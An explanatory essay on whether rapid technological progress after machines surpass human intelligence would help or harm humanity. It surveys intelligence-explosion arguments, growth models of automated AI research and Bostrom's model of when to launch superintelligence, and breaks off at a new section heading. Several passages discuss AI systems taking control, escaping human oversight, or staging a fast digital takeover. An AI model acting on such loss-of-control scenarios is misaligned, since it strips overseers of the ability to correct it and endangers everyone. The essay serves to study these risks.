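# Would very rapid technological progress after machines surpass human intelligence be good or bad for humanity?

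## What the question asks and where it came from

Since the early 1950s, mathematicians and computer scientists have considered what would happen if machines became better than people at research. Many expected that technology would then advance far faster than ever before, because the machines would also take over the work of improving machines. Most of the discussion has been about whether such machines would be good to have. A separate question is whether, if humanity is going to reach a far more advanced state of technology, it would do better to get there quickly or slowly.

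Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the question its sharpest form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that developments once thought a million years away would probably follow in the next century. In a parenthesis he noted that the novelist Greg Bear had pictured the major changes happening "in a matter of hours". The reference was to "Blood Music", a story Bear published in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983 and expanded into a novel in 1985. The figure of hours therefore entered the discussion from fiction, and Vinge offered no calculation to support it. He wrote that he had only analogies to go on in describing the world a month or two, or a day or two, after the first superhuman machine.

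Vinge's main analogy compares natural selection with human thought. Natural selection tests changes on living creatures, so animals often adapt no faster than selection can work. Humans can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a machine that ran such tests at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He called this event "the Singularity", a point past which existing models of the world stop working. He did not think speed alone would produce the full effect. He doubted, for example, that a dog's mind run at very high speed, for what the dog would experience as a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

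### Good's argument and its condition

The mechanism behind Vinge's prediction came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. The usual word now is superintelligence, which means an AI system, or many together, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It should therefore be able to improve on the design people gave it, and the improved machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

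He was not the first to expect machines to surpass humans quickly. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quoted the remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject.

Good's reasoning doesn't depend on speed. It holds whether a machine needs an hour or ten years to design a better one. People most often cite his argument for a sudden transformation, but his own picture was slower than Bear's. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined people teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, he expected medicine and other pressing fields to make "giant strides every month". By an "explosive" development he meant one far faster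 than any science had seen before. An associate editor of the volume added a note that some problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a high-quality artificial intelligence.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would be relying on the machine for advice on how to control it, so the advice would be useful only if the machine was already cooperative. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the task of securing this cooperation, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

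Despite the condition, Good opened the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, which implies that delay is dangerous. But three years earlier, he had also predicted overpopulation once machines eliminated disease, unemployment once robots did the work, and conflict between rival machines unless the world settled on a single one under the United Nations.

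### Those who wanted speed and those who feared it

Vinge quoted Good's condition and doubted that any machine would satisfy it. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he thought nobody could prevent its arrival. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, but suggested that it might not be the most frightening, since minds of roughly human ability might survive as components in larger systems, doing nothing but processing signals. The essay also describes a possible golden age, with lives as long as the universe can last, but he thought a mind that kept growing for long enough would feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He did not conclude whether the new era would be good or bad, because he thought it was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".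 Though optimistic about technology, he admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had fewer doubts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he described a future in which people gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. But Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted him as giving humanity only a better than even chance of surviving.

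Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to do this "as fast as possible", for two main reasons. First, he argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that it was better for the superintelligence to come first because intelligence can have a conscience. Second, delay would condemn many people then alive to die of old age, and he mentioned that all four of his grandparents were still living. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target date.

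He soon began to doubt that high intelligence would bring benevolence. The Singularity Institute, which he co-founded in 2000, came to describe its aim as working out how to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion "good rather than bad", which is different from trying to make one happen soon.

The worry about machines' speed is older than Vinge's essay. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may lose control of their machines simply because people are slow. By the time a driver notices the danger and stops the car, it may already have hit the wall. The argument applies to any machine that acts faster than its operators can understand what it is doing, even one without superhuman intelligence.

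Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the worry to whole fields of technology. He singled out robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, so that one robot could become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He drew a parallel with the development of the atomic bomb. The physicists had started work because they feared Hitler would get the weapon first, but they continued after Germany surrendered, which Joy attributed mostly to the momentum that had built up. Within a month of the first test, two bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and by 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy took this history as a warning about "the danger that things will move too fast".

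Much of what Joy feared, though, could also happen if progress were slow. He borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec the example of South America's marsupials, which mammals from the north displaced over a few thousand years. He also worried that people would drift into depending on machines that they could no longer risk switching off. The remark in his essay that bears most directly on speed came from his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured. Hillis's reassurance, like Good's optimism, is also conditional, since it applies only if change is gradual.

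### Speed apart from the destination

Most of these writers were answering several questions at once: where technological progress leads, how likely humanity is to get there safely, when it will get there, and how the transition affects the people who live through it. Vinge was judging where progress leads when he doubted that good and evil would still apply. Good's opening sentence is a claim about the chance of getting there safely. Yudkowsky's mention of his grandparents relates to the timing, and Hillis's remark about getting used to things is about living through the transition.

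To ask whether faster progress is better, we have to compare histories that lead towards the same technologies at different speeds. Suppose two histories both lead towards superintelligence and whatever medicine and industry it makes possible, but the change takes a day in one and two centuries in the other. Thinking superintelligence bad in itself, or longing for it, doesn't settle which history is better, because both lead towards it.

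Even if we hold the destination fixed, humanity may not reach it. Speed may raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe on the way, which is one of the main reasons speed could matter. Yudkowsky argued that delay "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species". If he was right, waiting has drawbacks and no benefits. But he was wrong if people can use the extra time to make the machines more reliable, in which case waiting may do a great deal of good. Waiting also does harm if other dangers build up in the meantime, such as the superweapon he feared. Much of the disagreement about speed is about which of these effects is largest.

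The date of the transition and its pace are also separate, though people easily confuse them. Machines might pass human ability in 2040 and remake the world in a day, or pass it in 2030 and take fifty years. The faster transition would start ten years later and end forty years sooner. A pause, meaning a deliberate, temporary halt to developing or deploying more capable AI, delays the start but doesn't necessarily slow what follows. Vinge's wish that the event were a thousand years away was likewise about the date; an event that takes hours would still take hours in 2993. A fair comparison of speeds measures time in each scenario from when machines pass human ability. Faster progress then brings both its benefits and its dangers sooner, and their earlier arrival counts as an effect of speed.

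### Three speeds

"Fast" can mean very different speeds, and much depends on which one is meant. In the hours case, Bear's image, the world is transformed within hours or days of machines passing human ability. In the decade case, about a century of technological change happens in ten years or less. In the ordinary case, technology advances at roughly the rate of the twentieth century, even though machines now do the research. Which of these is physically possible is a separate question, and economists' models of growth have some bearing on it.

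The Moon landing in 1969 came 66 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903. In the decade case, with progress ten times as fast as usual, the same advance would take less than seven years. If the hours case meant a century of change in one day, a modest reading of a transformed world, progress would be about 36,500 times as fast as usual, and the advance would take about sixteen hours.

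A judgment about one of these speeds may not apply to the others. For a healthy forty-year-old hoping for a cure for ageing, it makes little difference whether the cure takes an afternoon or ten years, but a great deal whether it takes ten years or a hundred. For a parliament that has to write laws for the new technologies, the difference between an afternoon and ten years matters more, because ten years, though short, leaves time for debates, elections and the correction of early mistakes. An argument that progress over a decade would be better than progress at the ordinary pace therefore doesn't show that progress within hours would be better too.

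### Whose interests count

People who agree on every fact about the three speeds could still disagree about which is best, because they may differ over whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist matter, while the impersonal view also includes those of everyone who might live in the future. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, matters much more on the impersonal view, because such a catastrophe would also mean the loss of all the generations that might have followed.

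Suppose a faster route would save a billion living people from dying of old age but add one percentage point to the chance of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the added risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the faster route is better on the person-affecting view. If extinction would prevent a trillion future people from living, the added risk amounts to ten billion expected lives lost, so the slower route is better on the impersonal view.

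Different numbers would give different answers, and either view could support haste or delay. If Good was right that survival depends on building the machine early, a person who cares mostly about future generations should want to hurry. People alive today may want things besides a longer life, such as a say in what happens or a world they still understand, and a very fast transition might deny them both. Yudkowsky gave two reasons for haste. The first, the race against the superweapon, concerns the survival of the species and future generations, while the second, old age, concerns people alive now. He expected both reasons to support the same course, but they do so only if haste doesn't reduce the species' chances of survival, or reduces them so little that the lives saved now outweigh the loss.

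## How quickly could machines change the world?

Good's argument explains why machines that design machines might improve quickly, but not how quickly. There are two rates to estimate: how fast AI could improve once AI systems do the research, and how fast better AI would change the world outside computers. The second could be far lower.

Suppose a company has an AI system that does AI research about as well as its human staff. The company runs many copies, and they find ways to train the next system with less computation, or to get better work out of the same computation. The company then replaces the old system with the new one. It now has more researchers, or better ones, on the same hardware, so the next improvement should arrive sooner, unless it is also harder to find.

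Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how large a workforce of AI researchers might be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for work that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and their estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than present ones.

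Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements because a company can use better software almost immediately. Better chips also contribute to the feedback loop, but companies usually have to wait years for the factories that make them.

### The growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many researchers use to describe the loop:

dA/dt = kA^r

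Here A is the capability of the AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent r describes how strongly that rate depends on current capability.

If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With r at one half, a first doubling that takes twelve months is followed by one of seventeen months and one of twenty-four. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. With r at 2, doublings take twelve months, then six, then three, and infinitely many of them fit into two years, so the curve rises towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, at the two-year mark. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, but the equation might still describe a long stretch of growth before it stops applying.

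The exponent r in the growth equation depends on how research works. Economists often use a model from Charles Jones, in which progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ (lambda) and on the existing stock of ideas raised to the power 1 − β (beta). A low λ means researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. A high β means ideas quickly become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, and doubling A doubles the effective number of researchers, then r is 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β.

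Chan and colleagues use r for a different quantity, the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. This ratio passes 1 at the same point as Ord's exponent, so the threshold for acceleration is the same. They take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9.

Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at four and a half months, in line with recent gains in training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that AI research is fully automated,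 that returns stay the same, and that nothing else slows progress.

The estimates are imprecise. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress would fade. The average λ is also surprisingly high. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, whereas economists normally assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers, which could give a figure that is too high or too low.

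The companies were also buying far more computing power during the years the data cover. The estimates may credit researchers with some progress that came from the added hardware, in which case returns would be lower once hardware stopped growing so fast. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, and including these would raise the figure.

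If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate without limit, they would all be over in about 19 months, two months after the tenfold mark. Those last two months are the least believable part of the model and the only part that resembles the hours case.

### What could hold the loop back

Chan and colleagues' calculation allows for one of the four frictions they name, diminishing returns, through β and λ. It leaves out the other three: shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time.

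Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to be convincing, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce explosive progress, because millions of automated researchers would compete for the same machines. Nobody has yet established whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials, but some algorithms show their advantages only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training hardware. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then achieve little until the company using them built more data centres.

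Training data may run short in some fields but not in others. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can also learn from their own successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. This is partly true of AI research, but much less so of biology, where checking an answer often requires laboratory experiments.

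Hard-to-automate tasks matter because the parts of a process that don't improve limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps, each using half of the computation, and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one of them. The total falls by about half, and further improvements to that step barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining step. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Very fast automation might overcome these obstacles in theory, but there is little evidence about which research tasks will take longest to automate.

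The last source of delay is training time. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, and developers can't use the model before training ends, however many researchers they have. They can sometimes improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

### Generation time

Ord's main contribution is to show how much depends on this last friction. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in ability immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a better system contributes nothing until the end of its generation time, the time it takes to design, train and deploy it.

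If each generation takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of generations fit before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if capability squares every 90 days, it goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

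Growth can reach an asymptote only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Generations lasting one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would add up to an infinite time, but if the first lasts one year and each one after it lasts half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. Capability must also grow without limit, but the gain per generation can be small. Ord therefore treats this extreme kind of explosive growth as depending almost entirely on shortening the generations.

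In this illustration, which is not a forecast, capability doubles with each generation. The first generation takes 90 days, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before.

| Doublings completed | Days since the start | Capability, compared with the start | Length of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 90 days |
| 4 | 228 | 16 times | 22 days |
| 8 | 283 | 256 times | 5 days |
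| 13 | 297 | about 8,000 times | 21 hours |
| 22 | just under 300 | about 4 million times | 51 minutes |

All the generations together take 300 days (90 divided by 0.3). Generations become shorter than an hour only after 22 doublings, when less than three hours remain. So even in a process that grows without limit, an observer would see nearly ten months of rapid but recognisable progress before improvements began to arrive daily, though the last day alone would look like an overnight explosion.

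A minimum generation time changes the ending. If no generation can be shorter than a week, the process follows the table for eight doublings and then settles into one doubling a week, which would still bring 52 doublings in a year if nothing else intervened. With a minimum of 30 days, capability has risen only sixteenfold by day 228 and then doubles about twelve times a year.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time between generations of AI systems. AI systems can redesign their scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop producing gains. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop and apply. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines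 replaced people in AI development, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations could get no shorter, and flatten out as capability neared some limit. The hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm might set that limit well below the best intelligence physically possible.

He doesn't find this reassuring in itself, because AI research that ran at a constant ten times its human speed would produce a decade of progress each year, even without an asymptote.

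### From better AI to a changed world

Everything so far has been about progress in AI, but the three speeds describe how fast the wider world changes. A company could have vastly better AI while hospitals, roads and power grids stayed as they were.

The AI systems themselves may explain part of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow kind has to improve for the loop to run. AI might therefore improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at messier tasks. Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress, for instance if a system built to improve algorithms discovered a way for machines to learn new jobs from very little data.

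The speed of progress also depends on how long it takes to test ideas. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but its tests take just as long as a less intelligent agent's. Luuk assumed that a physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Most of that gap follows from the assumed test times, so the simulation illustrates the bottleneck but doesn't measure how large it would be in reality. A real superintelligence might also design faster tests, which Luuk's agents cannot do.

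Permits have a similar effect. When Luuk made the agents wait for authorisation at certain steps of the digital task, a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The highly intelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting took up most of its time. People can also refuse permission. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

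In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the best-developed case for rapid change despite these obstacles. They argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade, as if the history of 1925 to 2025 were squeezed into ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. They measure the latter by the efficiency and scale of training and by the computing power available to run models. This difference hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but once AI matches the total human effort, nearly all further growth in the total would come from AI.

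They then estimate how much more research effort it would take to make a century of progress in ten years. They set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, so going ten times as fast takes about 21 times the effort. They set β at 2.4 to allow for ideas becoming harder to find, so effort must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace. Together, these mean that research effort must increase roughly 600-fold over the ten years.

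Their conservative scenario supplies far more than that. It assumes that training runs stop growing when AI reaches human level and that no software feedback loop occurs. AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which in their model yields more than three centuries of progress. A century of progress in a decade therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Their figures for technology as a whole put the returns to research effort at about 0.3, far below the threshold for self-driven acceleration, so the speed-up comes from the amount of new research labour.

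The weak point is the assumption that thinking can replace everything else that research requires. More researchers can't shorten a trial that must follow patients for five years, and extra thinking adds less and less if laboratories and pilot plants don't multiply along with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress below what their model implies. They reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so slow fields reduce it without stopping it. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and drug development and high-energy physics least. Their reply is reasonable if the fast fields account for much of what people count as technological change, but weaker if most new technologies, whatever field they begin in, eventually need a factory or a trial.

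### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how far a machine could get without the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky argued that a single project might cross a threshold beyond which its AI improved itself mostly by its own efforts and left everyone else behind. In a paper from the same year, which Luuk quotes, he put the time from that threshold to superintelligence at "weeks or less". He relied on the idea that a few deep insights about intelligence could matter more than large amounts of labour and capital, much as modest changes to the brain separated humans from other apes.

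Hanson thought that ability comes mainly from a large stock of knowledge and many small innovations. Firms copy, buy and sell these, so he expected the leading project to stay roughly level with its rivals and dependent on them. But judging by the earlier shifts to farming and industry, he suggested that the next one might leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. The two men were arguing at least as much about whether one machine or a whole economy would take off as about speed.

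The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined a "fast takeoff" as one lasting minutes, hours or days, though his definition is not evidence that one will happen.

Events since 2008 have resembled Hanson's picture more than Yudkowsky's. Several companies have advanced close together, and AI developers are now spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. But this history is only a weak test of Yudkowsky's claim, which was about what would happen once AI did most of the work of improving AI. Until recently, AI did very little of that work.

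### How far automation has gone

By 2026 AI was doing a good deal of that work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in the roughly six months to August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

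These figures describe how much work AI does, but a company's progress may speed up by much less. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and the tasks given to AI may have been among the easier ones. In surveys by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's own researchers reported a gain of about four times from Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. AI also still can't do some research tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company has not yet built a system that could design its successor entirely on its own, and such a system is not inevitable.

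Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such reports into a test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that gain yields about 1% more research effort, which eventually yields another 1% improvement in algorithms. The loop just sustains itself at 15% per point and accelerates above that.

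They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point by spreading the fourfold gain Anthropic reported over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was still in doubt whether AI benefited programmers. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

The shortfall is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research effort at 1, because algorithms and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. Chan and colleagues use a range of 1.2 to 1.9, which would lower the threshold to between 8% and 13% a point. The comparison is rough, since the two papers count research inputs differently. Still, a plausible change in this one assumption could remove some or all of the shortfall, while a more sceptical reading of Anthropic's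 fourfold figure would widen it.

The average also covers a period in which the benefit was rising, so the latest models may add more per point than 9%. In a research note accompanying the paper, METR (2026) lists reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power. METR does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. More fundamentally, Ord cautions that no measurement over a limited stretch can settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on the whole path ahead, including how short generations can become.

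Forecasts vary widely too. In a survey METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave a median 8% chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

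### How plausible each speed looks

None of these estimates leads to the hours case. A century of change in a day would require progress to run 36,500 times faster. For AI progress alone to speed up that much, software in Chan and colleagues' model would have to double in quality about 39 times after full automation, a roughly 500-billion-fold improvement. Reaching that speed would take more than a year and a half in the model. By comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse's rapid scenario, which includes a software feedback loop, allows for a billion-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over ten years.

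Factories would then have to produce new machines, and laboratories would have to finish their experiments, within the same day. A full transformation within hours therefore looks extremely unlikely. Software can spread through computer networks in hours, however, and Luuk treats purely digital action as the main exception to his argument. A takeover or collapse of digital systems could happen that quickly and would be momentous, but it would not give people a century's worth of progress in medicine and industry.

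The decade case is a serious possibility. It requires AI that can replace human researchers across most fields, and enough laboratories, robots and factories to turn ideas into products. It does not require an asymptote, or even a self-sustaining software loop. The main doubt is about the physical steps, on which there is much less evidence than on the growth of AI itself. Software would probably change first and construction last.

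Progress could also plausibly continue at its usual pace. AI has so far had little measurable effect on economic output, and in a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said it had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This shows how slowly firms absorb a new tool, but it is weak evidence about machines that could do the research themselves. The history of research provides a stronger reason. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. If ideas keep getting harder to find and physical work holds back most fields, a great deal of machine research might only maintain that rate.

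For progress to continue at its ordinary pace, bottlenecks would have to offset an increase in research effort thousands or millions of times larger than the twentieth century's. An intermediate pace, such as a century of change in twenty or thirty years, seems at least as likely as either the ordinary pace or a century of change in a decade.

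## What waiting costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year without it would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. This is the strongest reason to want rapid progress, and it applies even if we give no weight to future generations.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Bostrom made his name by warning about existential risk, so the paper surprised many of his readers. It adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. The paper responds partly to Yudkowsky, who in 2000 wanted superintelligence as soon as possible but now argues for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will die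 within a few decades anyway if nobody builds it.

### How soon medicine could deliver

The argument depends on how quickly superintelligence would save lives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), describes the essay's central idea as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade, once AI amounts to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei thought AI might reach that level as early as late 2026, but that it might take a few years longer. Bostrom cites the essay to support his claim that superintelligence could greatly accelerate medicine.

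Amodei's forecast matches the decade case. MacAskill and Moorhouse think technology as a whole could advance that fast, but they expect drug development to lag behind, which weakens the argument that rapid progress would save lives. Amodei has since written a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the risks of the same transition, though he still favours going ahead.

Bostrom says that AI just short of superintelligence probably wouldn't cut death rates quickly, because many treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach enough of the world's people. Yet in his model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. A superintelligence would presumably design better treatments and better trials, but some trials would still take years.

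Suppose a cure for ageing needs five years of testing and then reaches everyone gradually over the following ten. About 620 million people would die in the meantime who would have lived if everyone had received the cure on the day it was discovered. Discovering it in an afternoon instead of a year would save 62 million people, but it wouldn't shorten testing or distribution. People close to death might reasonably accept treatments with much less testing, which would save some of them.

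### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which other writers have used. The patient faces a small risk of death each day without the operation, and the risks add up. The operation may kill the patient but may also give them many healthy years. A sensible patient would compare the two dangers, and might wait if a more skilful surgeon was likely to become available.

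His first calculation compares only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year, without ageing, would live about 1,400 years on average.

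If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the limit would be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The arithmetic of the surgery comparison is fair, because doing nothing is also fatal. But a patient usually risks only their own life and can refuse, while a failed launch would kill healthy children and people who had objected to it. There is also a difference between eight billion people dying over a century, with descendants to succeed them, and the same people dying at once and leaving nobody behind.

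### How long to wait

Between launching now and never launching lies the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom models this with a death rate before launch, m0, of 1/40 a year and a death rate after a successful launch, m1, of 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls continuously at a rate L, so that after t years it is

p(t) = p0 × e^(−Lt)

(Bostrom writes r for this rate.) A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are then

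E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1

The first term counts the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + L)

With L at 0.1, p* is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine and a half years to fall to that level.

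When the risk that the launch fails is 50%, another year of safety work lowers it by about five percentage points. A person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but would lose a very long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which is half the time. The loss is therefore equivalent to about 1.25 percentage points, much less than the gain. As the risk falls, each year of work removes less of it, and dying before the launch is more likely to mean missing a very long life. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk is 19%.

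Bostrom's own table gives 9.4 years for this case. He takes 10% progress to mean that the risk falls by exactly a tenth each year, so L is about 0.105 and p* is 18.6%. Waiting raises a person's expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

The wait depends heavily on how quickly safety improves. These are the results for a starting risk of 50%:

| Fall in risk each year | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | Best wait |
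|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Launch now |
| 1% | 69% | Launch now |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, a year's work removes half a percentage point, which is less than the 1.25 points lost by waiting that year. If it falls by 90% a year, the danger is nearly gone within two years, and waiting longer gains little. From the same starting risk, the best wait is longest, at just under ten years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

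An early launch carries about a 1% risk of killing everyone if progress is very fast, but about a 50% risk if progress is very slow. In the slow case, the only argument for launching now is that the risk will hardly fall while the people now alive grow old.

Assuming a constant death rate simplifies the mathematics but overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If one person in forty died each year, a population of eight billion would lose 200 million people a year, about three times the actual number. Most people die old, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses less than 1% of its members in the next year. If the death rate stayed at its actual level of about 0.8%, the best wait under the formula would be about 20 years, long enough for the risk to fall from 50% to about 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhere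 between nine and 20 years.

### Discounting and the value of extra years

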